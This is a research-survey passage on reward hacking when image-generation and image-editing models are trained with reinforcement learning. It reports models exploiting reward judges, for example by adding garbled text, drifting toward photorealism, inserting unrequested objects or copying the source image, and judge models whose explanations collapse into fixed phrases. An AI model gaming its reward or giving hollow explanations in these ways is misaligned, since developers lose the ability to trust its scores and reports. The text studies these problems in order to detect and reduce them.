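The most detailed test of these ideas is from text-to-image training. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues described a training method that adds two checklist rewards to a preference reward, which is either PickScore or a model trained on Arena's votes. A language model writes yes-or-no questions in advance for each of 10,000 training prompts, and a vision-language model answers them for each generated picture.

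The faithfulness reward is the share of questions about requested content that are answered "yes". Some questions depend on earlier ones. For a colouring page with tiny skulls, the first question is whether there are skulls and the next is whether they are tiny. If there are no skulls, the size question automatically counts as a "no". The constraint reward works the same way with questions about unwanted content, such as whether the background is plain when the prompt asked for no background.

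The recipe normalises each reward separately before combining them, using that reward's average and standard deviation over the current batch. Without this step, a preference score that varies by several points would outweigh a faithfulness score that varies by a tenth of a point. The step comes from *GDPO* (2026), which identifies another problem with normalising the sum of the raw scores.

Suppose a group contains two pictures, and one passes a single check while the other passes none. Their totals are 1 and 0, which normalise to +1 and −1. If the better picture passes two checks, the totals are 2 and 0, which also normalise to +1 and −1. Normalising each check separately gives the better picture +1 for passing one check and +2 for passing both. Ban and colleagues did not test this step on its own, but a similar separation clearly helped the editor trained with ARRO.

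The gates switch off a reward for prompts where it makes no sense. An extra flower is a fault in a logo that should have no background, but a reasonable choice in an Impressionist scene of a country road. A language model therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open to additions, and the constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, about 31% of the total. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand, and the language model agreed with them 89.5% of the time about whether a prompt was strict.

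The table gives win rates against the untrained FLUX.2-dev. Gemini and GPT stand for the judges Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4.

| Rewards in training | Arena reward, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT | PickScore, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
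| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.611 |

Preference and faithfulness are examples of rewards that miss different flaws. Training on preference alone produced attractive pictures that left out requested details, while training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and dropped requested styles. Neither reward alone clearly improved on the base model, but combining them did.

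Combining the preference and faithfulness rewards created its own exploit. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model trained on both rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such additions make a requested object easier for the checklist judge to recognise. The constraint reward is meant to discourage them, but applying it to every prompt also led the model to remove harmless background detail and leave flat white space.

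The gate improved all four results, though with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gain with Arena's reward was less than one percentage point. Constraints mattered more for Ideogram-4, the stronger base model. With Arena's reward and Gemini as the judge, its win rate was 0.266 after preference training, 0.401 with faithfulness added, and 0.553 with gated constraints as well.

The rewards may still share errors. Ban and colleagues built their preference reward on Qwen3.6-27B and used the same model to answer the checklist questions. All three rewards could therefore fail to penalise a defect that this model tends to miss.

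### Detecting and vetoing known exploits

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of their best FLUX.2 model and found two recurring exploits. The model sometimes added unrequested, garbled writing, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. It also drifted toward photorealism when the prompt specified another style. For a prompt naming the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model drew a storybook picture and the trained model produced something closer to a photograph.

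They built a detector for each exploit, again using Qwen3.6-27B. The text detector checks a single picture for misspelled, meaningless or needlessly repeated writing. Photorealism is harder to assess from one picture, so the other detector compares the trained model's picture with the base model's picture for the same prompt to determine which looks more like a photograph. It compares them in both orders to reduce position bias. A gate turns this detector off when the prompt is for a photograph.

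The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward. If $z$ is a picture's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the new score is

$$\bar{z} = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

If a picture is flagged for the exploit, a positive preference score becomes zero and a negative score stays the same. Pictures without the exploit get no bonus. The recipe then adds the faithfulness score and, for strict prompts, the constraint score.

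Suppose a prompt asks for a café table with several objects and no writing. The prompt is not strict, so the constraint reward is off. The next table compares the veto with the simpler option of adding the detector's verdict as another normalised reward. It uses invented scores and assumes that a quarter of the batch has garbled text, which makes the added reward about +0.6 for a clean picture and −1.7 for a flagged one.

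| Picture | Preference | Faithfulness | Total without detector | Total with veto | Total with added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, garbled napkin | +1.5 | +0.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Plain, no writing | +0.6 | +0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Dull but complete, garbled napkin | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Dull, objects missing, no writing | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

Without a detector, the attractive picture with the garbled napkin ranks first. The veto and the added reward both put the plain, clean picture first. But the added reward also ranks the picture with missing objects above the complete one, because avoiding writing earns points that can make up for leaving things out. The policy can therefore exploit the detector too. The veto avoids this, but it does nothing about a garbled picture whose preference score is already negative.

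In Ban and colleagues' experiments, the veto clearly beat the added reward:

| Use of detectors | Arena reward, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT | PickScore, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.611 |
| Added as a reward | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Veto on every prompt | 0.559 | 0.570 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Veto on applicable prompts | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |

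With Arena's reward and Gemini as the judge, the win rate was 0.635 with the veto and 0.526 with the added reward. The veto helped a lot with Arena's reward, but made almost no difference with PickScore when Gemini was the judge.

However, training with detectors did not beat training without them. The win rates, 0.635 and 0.642, have 95% confidence intervals that overlap almost completely, and both models scored 0.563 on 791 prompts from an outside benchmark. So the best evidence for the veto shows that it is a less harmful way to use detectors, not that detectors improve the model overall.

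The detectors did change which comparisons the model won. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins for the model trained with detectors and 3% for the model trained without them, while faithfulness accounted for 16% and 9%. But the model trained with detectors also had more clear losses to the base model, 234 compared with 204. Suppressing the two exploits apparently made the model worse in other ways, perhaps because false alarms cancelled the preference scores of good pictures.

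### Averaging the trained models

Only 92 of those clear losses occurred on the same prompts, so the two models had partly different weaknesses. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged them. Each training run had left the base model's weights alone and learned a small set of changes to add to them. The averaged model uses half of each set:

$$\Delta\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta_{\text{without detectors}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta_{\text{with detectors}}$$

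Averaging the two models needs no further training and produces a single model that takes the usual amount of compute to run. With Arena's reward, the averaged model had a win rate of 0.660 when Gemini was the judge, compared with 0.642 and 0.635 for the two original models. With PickScore, its win rate was 0.626, compared with 0.581 and 0.571. It also did best when GPT-5.4 was the judge and on the outside prompts, where it scored 0.601. In live voting, people preferred it to the base model.

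The improvement with Arena's reward is small enough that the confidence intervals overlap, and Ban and colleagues trained each model only once. But the results are consistent across both preference rewards, both judges and both sets of prompts, so they are less likely to be due to luck.

Averaging two saved versions from the same run with detectors gave only 0.644 with Arena's reward and 0.561 with PickScore, so the benefit seems to come mainly from combining models trained on different rewards. The averaged model had a win rate of 0.560 where only the model without detectors had clearly lost to the base model, 0.397 where only the model with detectors had lost, and 0.304 where both had lost.

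Averaging can also dilute a good model with poor ones. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo separately on CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP and averaged the four sets of changes equally. The averaged model's pictures scored higher than the base model's on both ICT and HP in 27.0% of cases, compared with 36.2% for the model trained on HP alone. The two FLUX.2 models had each improved on the base model before averaging, whereas the models trained on CLIP and HPS had learned from weak rewards.

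### Exploits that nobody has seen yet

The main objection to detectors is that they catch only exploits someone has already noticed. A veto on garbled writing does not penalise extra fingers, and suppressing one exploit may leave another as the easiest way to raise the score. ArtifactReward covers a wider range of faults, but its prompt still reflects the kinds of defect in its 200 examples.

Developers can repeat an audit by training a model, examining its failures, adding a detector and training again. Ban and colleagues carried out one such round for FLUX.2 and stopped after the first stage for Ideogram-4 because they saw no clear exploits. Their results do not show whether new exploits would stop appearing after repeated rounds.

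Automatic inspection could make each round cheaper. In Ba and colleagues' system, GPT-4o's judgments of whether hacking had begun matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. Each inspection cost 1.5 cents, and all the inspections together made up about 0.4% of the cost of training. But this system also starts from known cases, because the researchers first collected examples of early collapse under each reward model and used them to describe what GPT-4o should look for.

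Developers who audit only the pictures that an automatic judge has marked as failures will miss any exploit the judge fails to detect. Auditing a random sample of high-scoring pictures would be more likely to reveal these exploits, especially if people examine the pictures without seeing the scores.

For editing models, some detectors would be easy to build because the source image provides a reference. Comparing pixels can identify an untouched copy, and a veto could cancel its consistency score. Unwanted changes are harder to catch because the detector has to distinguish them from changes the instruction allows. If it misses unrequested windows added to a house, it will not veto them, even if developers repeat the audit with the same judge.

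## Building reward models that are harder to fool

Formulas and vetoes depend on what the judge detects, so several teams have worked on the judge itself. Some make it collect evidence before scoring, and others improve its training examples.

### Describing the differences first

Zhao and colleagues noticed that vision-language models often miss details when they judge an edit, even though they can describe them when asked how two images differ. Their FIRM method therefore separates the two tasks when it labels training examples. First, a vision-language model receives the source and edited images without the instruction. It describes the obvious changes, then compares details such as the number, shape, texture and position of objects. An evaluator model then uses this description, both images and the instruction to score execution and consistency from 1 to 5.

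The researchers labelled about 370,000 examples this way and used them to train an eight-billion-parameter judge. Failed edits were rare in their source datasets, so they created more by rewriting instructions. For example, if an edit correctly turned a car red, changing the instruction to "make the car green" makes the same picture a failed edit.

During reinforcement learning, the trained judge scores edits using only the images and the instruction, without the description, so the description step can help only by improving the training labels. Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparison judge on labels made without the descriptions, so that step's contribution is unknown.

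The test of the judge used 301 edits that human experts had scored for execution and 256 they had scored for consistency. The table gives the average distance from the human score. The last row is calculated from the published counts of human scores.

| Judge | Execution error | Consistency error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| The same model, trained with FIRM | 0.53 | 0.73 |
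| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Always answering 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The improvement on execution is convincing, but on consistency the trained judge did barely better than a program that gives every edit a 4. Humans gave only 18 of the 256 edits a mark of 1 or 2, so the test contains few examples of severe content drift.

Average error is also a poor predictor of how a judge will behave in training. A judge that scores every edit exactly one point too high has an average error of 1, but it preserves the ranking and the score gaps within a group, which are all that matter there. A judge that gives every edit a 4 can have a smaller average error, but it gives the policy nothing to learn from.

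### Drawing boxes around the edit

For each evaluation, SpatialReward takes the source image, the instruction and the edited image, and locates the edit by writing the coordinates of a box around each edited object. It then explains its assessment, referring to the boxes by number, and scores the edit for success and over-editing. A special marker in the explanation prompts it to check the whole scene. It scores visual quality in a separate pass, using only the edited image.

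Long and colleagues assembled 260,000 training examples using three other models. Qwen3-VL-235B drew the boxes, Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed edits of people, and GPT-5 assessed the rest. Qwen3-VL then rewrote the explanations to refer to the boxes, and the researchers discarded examples in which the explanation contradicted what the boxes showed. After fine-tuning the judge on these examples, they trained it with GRPO on 7,000 difficult ones, using scores from Gemini 3.0 Flash as the reward.

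They measured each step on the EditReward-Bench from *EditScore*:

| Version of the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without boxes | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuned to draw boxes | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned to use the boxes in its reasoning | 77.8% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 80.3% |

The boxes account for 3.5 of the six points. The other 2.5 came from reinforcement learning, which Long and colleagues did not try on a judge without boxes. Even without boxes, SpatialReward beat EditScore's 69.0% by more than five points, so nearly half of its lead did not come from the boxes. Stronger labelling models, more examples and a different formula for combining the marks could all have contributed.

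Boxes probably help most with judging the requested change, because the instruction indicates where to look. "Make the car red" directs the judge to the car but not to the windows of the house. To catch an unrequested change to the windows, the judge has to detect it while drawing its boxes or checking the whole scene. This may be why SpatialReward only matched GPT-5 on consistency.

### Checking one requirement at a time

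The verifier that Guo and colleagues described in April 2026 judges an edit against separate requirements, which they call principles. Seed-1.5-VL, a vision-language model from ByteDance, writes these from the source image and the instruction. For the red car, the principles might require the house and number plate to stay the same, the bodywork to be red, and the paint to have no smears. The verifier receives the principles with the images and the instruction, checks each one in writing, and then gives a single score.

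To train it, Guo and colleagues collected 200,000 source images with instructions, half of them chosen for difficulty, and had several editors produce about two million edits. A pool of vision-language models wrote assessments of each edit. Seed-1.5-VL rechecked every principle and kept the assessment with the most accurate checks as a training example.

The second stage used about 10,000 human choices between two edits. The verifier scores only one edit at a time, so the researchers developed Group Contrastive Preference Optimization (GCPO) to learn from these choices. The verifier assesses each edit in a pair several times, and each assessment gets a reward based on how its score compares with the scores for the other edit.

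Suppose three assessments of the preferred edit give scores of 8, 6 and 5, and three assessments of the rejected edit give 7, 4 and 3. The 8 is higher than all three scores for the rejected edit, so that assessment gets a reward of 1. The 6 and 5 are each higher than two of the three, so those assessments get 0.67. Scores for the rejected edit should be lower than those for the preferred edit. The 4 and 3 are lower than all three, so those assessments get 1, while the 7 is lower than only the 8, so that assessment gets 0.33. Training then reinforces the assessments whose reward is above the average for the same edit.

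| Training of the verifier | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 64.1% | 68.9% |
| Verification only | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Reasoning and verification | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| The same, then GCPO | 72.0% | 82.2% |

Both reasoning and verification helped, but the paper uses "verify" sometimes for the principles and sometimes for filtering training examples, so their separate effects can't be determined from the table. For the larger verifier, the 10,000 human choices added 6.8 points, about as much as verification did, even though they were less than 1% of the size of the earlier training data.

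The verifier scored 82.2% on the researchers' own test, whose edits came from the same three editors as the training data. On the public EditReward-Bench, it scored 78.2%, slightly below SpatialReward. The researchers' test also left out pairs that annotators had marked as the same, which are the pairs most like a group of edits late in training.

### Using checklists only in training

Writing out an assessment for every edit is slow when a training run needs hundreds of thousands of scores. CheckDistill (Cai et al., October 2026) uses written checks to train the judge, which can then score edits without them.

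Gemini 3.0 Flash writes a checklist of questions from the source image and the instruction before it receives any edited image, so it judges all edits of the same photograph by the same questions. It then answers each question for each edit, explains its answers and gives scores from 0 to 9. Cai and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with human choices, discarded examples where the two conflicted and kept about 40,000.

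After initial fine-tuning, training uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the images and the instruction, while the teacher also receives the checklist, the answers and the explanations. The student produces its marks, and training moves the probabilities it assigned to each possible mark toward the teacher's. An example counts for less if the teacher's mark is far from the original label. Developers keep only the student after training.

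The student's score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it assigns a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4. Two edits that would both have received a 7 can then get different scores, which reduces ties within a group.

Cai and colleagues tested several versions on MMRB2, a benchmark of human choices that includes edited images. All of them used the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

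| Version of the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, gives marks only | 55.8% |
| Untrained, receives a checklist | 58.9% |
| Untrained, receives a checklist with answers | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuned, gives marks only | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned, writes a checklist and answers first | 67.7% |
| CheckDistill, gives marks only | 72.3% |

Giving the untrained model the checklist questions alone added about three points, and including the answers added nearly twelve more. The questions helped little on their own because the model could not answer them reliably. In CheckDistill's training, however, a teacher given only the questions was almost as helpful as one also given the answers, and it produced a student with 72.1% accuracy.

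CheckDistill writes about 10 tokens (word fragments) per edit, compared with about 700 for the version that writes out its checks. Its lead over simpler training is smaller than it appears in the table. The same model trained with ordinary GRPO reached 69.7%, and CheckDistill fell to 70.0% when Cai and colleagues gave the teacher's doubtful marks full weight. Much of its advantage seems to come from giving those marks less weight.

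A checklist written in advance, like ARRO's, can miss faults that are not on it, such as a dog that has appeared on the pavement.

### Human ratings and borrowed ratings

The judges above learned mostly from labels written by other models, while EditReward learned from the ratings of trained annotators. Wu and colleagues took 9,557 combinations of source image and instruction, generated 12 edits of each with six editing models, and had annotators rate seven of the 12. Seven edits form 21 pairs, which gives about 200,700 pairs in total. The 200,000 expert preference pairs therefore appear to come from about 67,000 rated edits, and one mistaken rating can affect six pairs.

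Converting the ratings into pairs still improved the reward model. On GenAI-Bench, a public benchmark of human choices between edits, the model scored 64.0% when trained on pairs and 49.6% when trained to predict the ratings directly. GPT-5 scored 59.6%. Separate outputs for instruction following and visual quality also helped, since a version with one shared output scored 60.2%.

Some pairs tied overall because one edit followed the instruction better and the other looked better. Wu and colleagues included each of these pairs in the training data twice, once with each edit as the winner, and report that this made training more stable. But the opposite labels push the two edits toward equal scores, so the reward model learns that polish can make up for a changed background.

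For *EditScore*, a vision-language model wrote instructions for a varied set of photographs, five editors generated candidate edits for each instruction, and GPT-4.1 scored each edit and gave reasons. *EditScore* then excluded groups of edits in which even the best scored poorly, because the task was probably too hard for any editor, and groups in which the scores barely differed. The second filter leaves clearer examples, but it removes the close comparisons that a judge increasingly faces as the editor improves.

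The resulting judge is about as accurate as its teacher and, like its teacher, is weaker at judging consistency. In tests by Long and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter EditScore matched human judgments on 69.0% of overall comparisons and 59.4% of those about consistency. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 70.5% and 60.2%.

EditScore can perform better by scoring the same edit several times and averaging the scores. Each pass involves some randomness, so the reasoning differs. Guo and colleagues report that this raised the seven-billion-parameter version from 65.9% to 72.7% on EditReward-Bench. Like averaging several judges, this reduces only the random part of the error, and it takes several times as much computation.

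### Repairing unreliable labels

Human ratings are expensive and model ratings are flawed, so *R²LR* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of model ratings. The paper studies reference-based editing, in which the editing model also receives an image showing what to copy, such as a shade of paint. Six editing models produced 300,000 edits. Qwen3-VL-235B scored each edit from 0 to 5 on its match with the reference, execution, preservation of the source and visual quality, and people scored 20,000 of them.

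The method assumes that a judge's mark can be wrong in two ways. The judge may have assessed the edit properly but on a skewed scale, or it may have guessed. If $y$ is the mark a person would give and $m$ is the judge's mark, then

$$P(m \mid y) = \rho\,T(y,m) + (1-\rho)\,G(m)$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the judge made a real assessment, $T(y,m)$ is the probability that a real assessment gives the mark $m$ when the true mark is $y$, and $G(m)$ is the probability that the judge picks $m$ when guessing. The estimate of $\rho$ depends on how evenly the judge spread its probability over the six marks and on the wording of the instruction. Expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure, alternates between estimating which marks were guesses and refitting the other quantities. The 20,000 human marks keep the estimates tied to human judgement.

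Huang and colleagues then take the least reliable 5% of marks on each of the four dimensions and ask the judge again, showing it two similar edits with their human marks. If the new mark still looks unreliable, they discard the edit. The final step corrects the judge's skewed scale. Suppose that, for a certain kind of instruction, the judge gives a 3 to 70% of edits that people mark 4 and to 20% of edits that people mark 3. If both kinds of edit are equally common and no others get a 3, an edit that the judge marks 3 has a 78% chance of being one that people mark 4. The expected human mark is about 3.8, and the method records a 4.

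Before any repair, the labels that the method classified as reliable were off by 0.64 points on average, and those it classified as unreliable were off by 1.78. This is good evidence that the method can find bad labels. Correcting the scale lowered the average error on held-out edits from 1.17 to 0.99.

The researchers trained a reward model on the labels from each stage and tested it on 1,000 pairs with human marks. The table gives accuracy on pairs for which the human marks differed.

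| Labels used in training | Number of edits | Match with reference | Source preservation | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 300,000 | 71.7% | 76.3% | 71.6% |
| Scale corrected | 300,000 | 71.0% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Unreliable edits also removed | 250,688 | 73.1% | 83.3% | 76.3% |
| Some removed edits marked again and restored | 274,939 | 74.3% | 84.0% | 77.2% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the scale, particularly for source preservation. It did not help with matching the reference, where accuracy rose only after the researchers dealt with the guesses. Unlike EditReward, they directly penalized unequal scores for ties, with a penalty that depends on how reliable both labels are. On the same repaired labels, this reached 77.2%, compared with 75.1% for entering ties as two opposite choices.

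The best commercial judge in the test, a version of GPT-5.6, reached only 56.4%, but it scored edits in whole numbers from 0 to 5, so it could easily give two edits the same score and lose the comparison. Even the reward model trained on unrepaired labels beat it by 15 points, so label repair explains only a small part of the lead.

### Colour changes, noise and more votes

Ban and colleagues changed the colours of the training images for Arena's preference reward and added noise to individual pixels, but kept the human votes unchanged. The colour changes are a defence against a bias towards saturated images. If a vivid picture won its vote but the reward model is trained on a duller version, saturation becomes a less reliable clue to the winner, and the model has to rely more on other features.

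One drawback of this approach is that people sometimes do prefer a picture for its colours. The approach also works only for features that a program can change without altering the rest of the picture. This excludes the generic decoration that the trained FLUX.2 model produced, which no simple filter can add or remove. Ban and colleagues did not measure the effect of the perturbations, because they did not train a version without them.

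The best evidence on the value of more human data is that the win rate rose from 0.537 with 10,000 of Arena's votes to 0.642 with the full collection of about 5.6 million. But the reward models trained on fewer votes were snapshots from a single pass through the votes, in batches of 1,024, so the one with 10,000 votes had been updated only about ten times. The rise therefore combines the effects of more data and longer training, and a reward model trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 votes might have done better. The gains beyond 100,000 votes were also small enough that they could partly be chance.

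### Scores that include doubt

A reward model could also lower its score when it is unsure. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) proposed an early version of this idea. It compares a picture's score for the real prompt with its scores for altered prompts:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\tau}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the ordinary score of picture $x$ for prompt $y$, the sum runs over the real prompt and the altered ones, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the method separates them. For "two dogs on a beach", the altered prompts might ask for three dogs or two cats. If the picture scores about as well for the altered prompts, the reward model isn't really detecting what the picture shows, and the new score is low.

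The formula also removes some exploits. If glowing colours add 0.5 to a picture's score for every prompt, the increase cancels out. But the penalty for a malformed dog also cancels out, because the flaw would lower the score for every prompt about dogs. For editing, altered instructions such as "make the car green" could help test whether the requested edit was made, but they would not detect unrequested changes such as new windows.

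Later reward models mostly account for uncertainty in training. EditReward, following HPSv3, predicts a bell curve for each score instead of a single number. If two edits have average scores of 2 and 1 with no uncertainty, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 73%. That chance falls to about 68% if each score has a standard deviation of 1, and to about 62% if each has a standard deviation of 2. By increasing the standard deviations, the model can treat a puzzling human choice as a close call without changing its average scores much.

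R²LR adapts this approach but averages the penalty over random draws from the two curves, instead of averaging the predicted probability first. The penalty curve bends upward, so any spread in the scores raises the average penalty. The reward model can therefore always lower its penalty by predicting less uncertainty, even on pairs where it is wrong.

R²LR passes only the average score to reinforcement learning, and CheckDistill likewise passes only an expected score, so the reward doesn't reflect the reward model's uncertainty. An unfamiliar, over-edited picture with a high average score and a wide spread of scores therefore gets the same reward as a good edit with the same average and almost no spread. Subtracting a multiple of the spread would penalise the unfamiliar picture, but it would also discourage unusual edits that are correct.

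### Larger reward models

*RewardDance* (2025) scaled reward models for images and videos up to 26 billion parameters and concluded that larger ones resist reward hacking better. Its main evidence is that the scores from large reward models stayed varied during reinforcement learning. When a policy settles on one exploit, its images and their scores tend to become alike. Continued variation therefore suggests that the policy has not settled on an exploit, but doesn't prove it, because a policy can produce many different images that are all oversaturated.

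Larger editing judges are not consistently more accurate, even on fixed test images:

| Reward model | Smaller version | Larger version | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' verifier | 72.0% (3 billion) | 82.2% (7 billion) | Its own test |
| EditReward | 37.4% (3 billion) | 36.8% (7 billion) | Its own benchmark |
| CheckDistill | 72.6% (4 billion) | 72.3% (9 billion) | MMRB2 |
| CheckDistill | 51.8% (4 billion) | 56.7% (9 billion) | MER-Bench |

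Specialised training can matter more than size. *EditScore* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model about ten times the size of most of these judges, scored only 61% overall on EditReward-Bench and did worse than chance on consistency. Zhao and colleagues also found no benefit from a larger general judge. RewardDance's claim may still hold for reward models of different sizes trained on the same preference data, but that would not mean that any large judge is hard to exploit.

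### When a judge exploits its own training

Several of these judges were themselves trained with reinforcement learning, and during training a judge can exploit its reward just as an image model can. *IE-Critic-R1* (2025) describes a judge that explains its scores for edited images. When its developers trained it without first showing it examples of reasoning, its reward for accurate scores rose, but its explanations turned into fixed phrases because the reward didn't depend on how informative they were.

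The score may still be accurate in such a case, but the explanation is no longer evidence for it. A developer who reads "the background is well preserved" under every edit cannot tell from it whether the judge compared the backgrounds.

GCPO has a similar gap because it rewards an assessment only for ranking the two edits correctly. A verifier that wrongly says the windows are unchanged still receives the full reward if it scores the rejected edit lower. Guo and colleagues' verifier starts from filtered examples of reasoning, which should make it less likely to collapse into fixed phrases, but GCPO itself does not check whether the reasoning is true. Long and colleagues instead had Gemini 3.0 Flash check SpatialReward's outputs and penalise reasoning that the images did not support. This closes part of the gap, though SpatialReward can now learn to exploit Gemini's mistakes.

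When Cai and colleagues gave CheckDistill's teacher the correct marks along with the checklist, answers and explanations, the student's accuracy on MMRB2 fell from 72.3% to 70.1%. The teacher could take a shortcut by copying the marks without using the evidence, and its probabilities then probably contained less information about which edits are hard to judge.

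## Checking whether a higher score means a better image

The training score rises both when pictures improve and when the policy exploits the reward model. To tell which is happening, developers need evidence from outside the training run, but every kind they use can miss something.

### Metrics that training did not use

The easiest check is to score the images with metrics not used in training. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS, the object detector's scores fell as HPS rose, which exposed the problem. But when Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS, three other preference rewards rose slightly while the images became oversaturated. A metric therefore works as a check only if it detects flaws that the reward misses. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) cites the fact that its reward rose in step with GEdit scores as evidence that the reward is reliable, but the two would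 also rise together if they shared a bias.

Another weakness of editing metrics is that many reward leaving the image unchanged. *EditScore* used EmuEdit, a benchmark unlike the editors' training data, to test editors trained with different rewards. Two of the benchmark's three metrics use CLIP and DINO features to measure how similar the edited image is to the source image. The third measures how well the edited image matches a description of the intended result.

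| Reward in training | Similarity to source, CLIP | Similarity to source, DINO | Match with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.876 | 0.822 | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.871 | 0.814 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.884 | 0.843 | 0.312 |
| EditScore, 7 billion parameters | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.310 |

The paper cites the higher similarity as evidence in EditScore's favour. But an unedited copy of the input image would score the maximum 1.0 on both similarity metrics, and the match with the description barely changed. The editor may have become more careful, or it may have made fewer or smaller changes. Its GEdit score rose from 6.28 to 6.68, which makes widespread copying unlikely, but the EmuEdit numbers alone could not rule it out.

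Overall scores can also hide differences between tasks. *RewardHarness* (2026) trained the same small editor with its own reward and with EditReward. EditReward led to larger gains in adding and replacing objects, while RewardHarness led to larger gains in adjusting objects, extracting them and changing backgrounds.

The choice of test instructions also affects whether a check catches reward hacking. Ma and colleagues built a test set of 1,880 images and instructions around cases where existing editors fail. This set is harder than a sample of common edits, but it may miss new exploits that appear where older models had no trouble. For example, the black silhouettes that Zhao and colleagues found appeared mainly on short, easy prompts.

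### Why one judge is not enough

A more direct check is to have a judge compare the trained and base models' images for the same prompt. This shows whether training helped, but it does not reveal faults the two models share. For example, if both models copy the original photograph when the instruction is difficult, the comparison is a tie.

The result also depends on the judge, as it did for the FLUX.2 models that Ban and colleagues trained on a preference reward alone. They counted a win in both presentation orders as 1 and a split verdict as 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

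| Preference reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.507 (0.480–0.533) | 0.417 (0.394–0.441) |
| PickScore | 0.461 (0.434–0.487) | 0.517 (0.492–0.541) |

The two judges disagree about which reward is better. Their intervals do not overlap in either row, so the disagreement is not due to a small sample. The intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so adding more prompts would narrow them without bringing the judges' results closer together.

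GPT-5.4 judged only the checkpoint that Gemini had preferred from each run, which biases the comparison toward higher win rates from Gemini. This could explain part of the gap for Arena's reward, but not the result for PickScore, where GPT-5.4 gave the higher win rate.

A judge from another company is not necessarily independent of the reward. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels used to train EditScore, and it is also the usual judge for GEdit. An editor trained on EditScore could therefore learn GPT-4.1's preferences and score well on GEdit because of them. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* also warns that version updates to commercial judges may shift its scores, so a fair comparison has to score the old and new images with the same version.

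### Reading the failures

Win rates do not show what went wrong. Ban and colleagues trained their first-stage FLUX.2 model without detectors. It clearly beat its base model, but it also garbled writing and drifted toward photorealism, which only the audit of 205 failures revealed.

An audit of failures cannot show how common an exploit is, because it leaves out the pictures that won, and a picture with a garbled napkin can still win if the rest of it is attractive enough. The detectors that Ban and colleagues later built could help, since they can count an exploit in both wins and losses.

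### Blind votes from real users

Ban and colleagues also entered their models in Arena's public leaderboard, which converts blind votes into ratings on the Elo scale from chess. On this scale, a lead of $d$ points predicts a share of the votes equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

| Model | Arena rating | Predicted share of votes against its base model |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev (base model) | 1132.8 ± 14 | |
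| First-stage FLUX.2 | 1190.3 | 58% |
| Averaged FLUX.2 | 1202.1 ± 13 | 60% |
| Ideogram-4 (base model) | 1204 ± 4 | |
| Trained Ideogram-4 | 1223.5 ± 13 | 53% |

The averaged FLUX.2 model leads its base by 69 points, far more than the combined margin of about 19 points. Its 12-point lead over the first-stage model is within that margin. For Ideogram-4, the lead of about 20 points only just exceeds the margin.

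The votes also provide a rough check on the judges. For the averaged FLUX.2 model, the win rate was 0.660 with Gemini as judge and 0.572 with GPT-5.4, compared with about 0.60 predicted from the votes. For Ideogram-4, the win rates were 0.553 and 0.623 respectively, both higher than the 0.53 predicted from the votes. Both judges probably overstated how much training had improved Ideogram-4, although the comparison is imperfect because live users wrote different prompts and compared each model with many others.

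Blind votes are stronger evidence than a judge's score because they directly measure the human preferences that the reward is supposed to predict. The voters also do not share the errors of a particular vision-language model.

However, new voters on Arena may share the tastes of the earlier voters whose votes were used to train its preference reward. The training prompts also came from the site's users. If Arena's voters like dramatic lighting more than other people do, the reward will score it higher, training will add more of it, and new voters on the site will approve. Their votes would then confirm that the reward had predicted the preferences of Arena's voters, but not that illustrators or newspaper editors would like the pictures.

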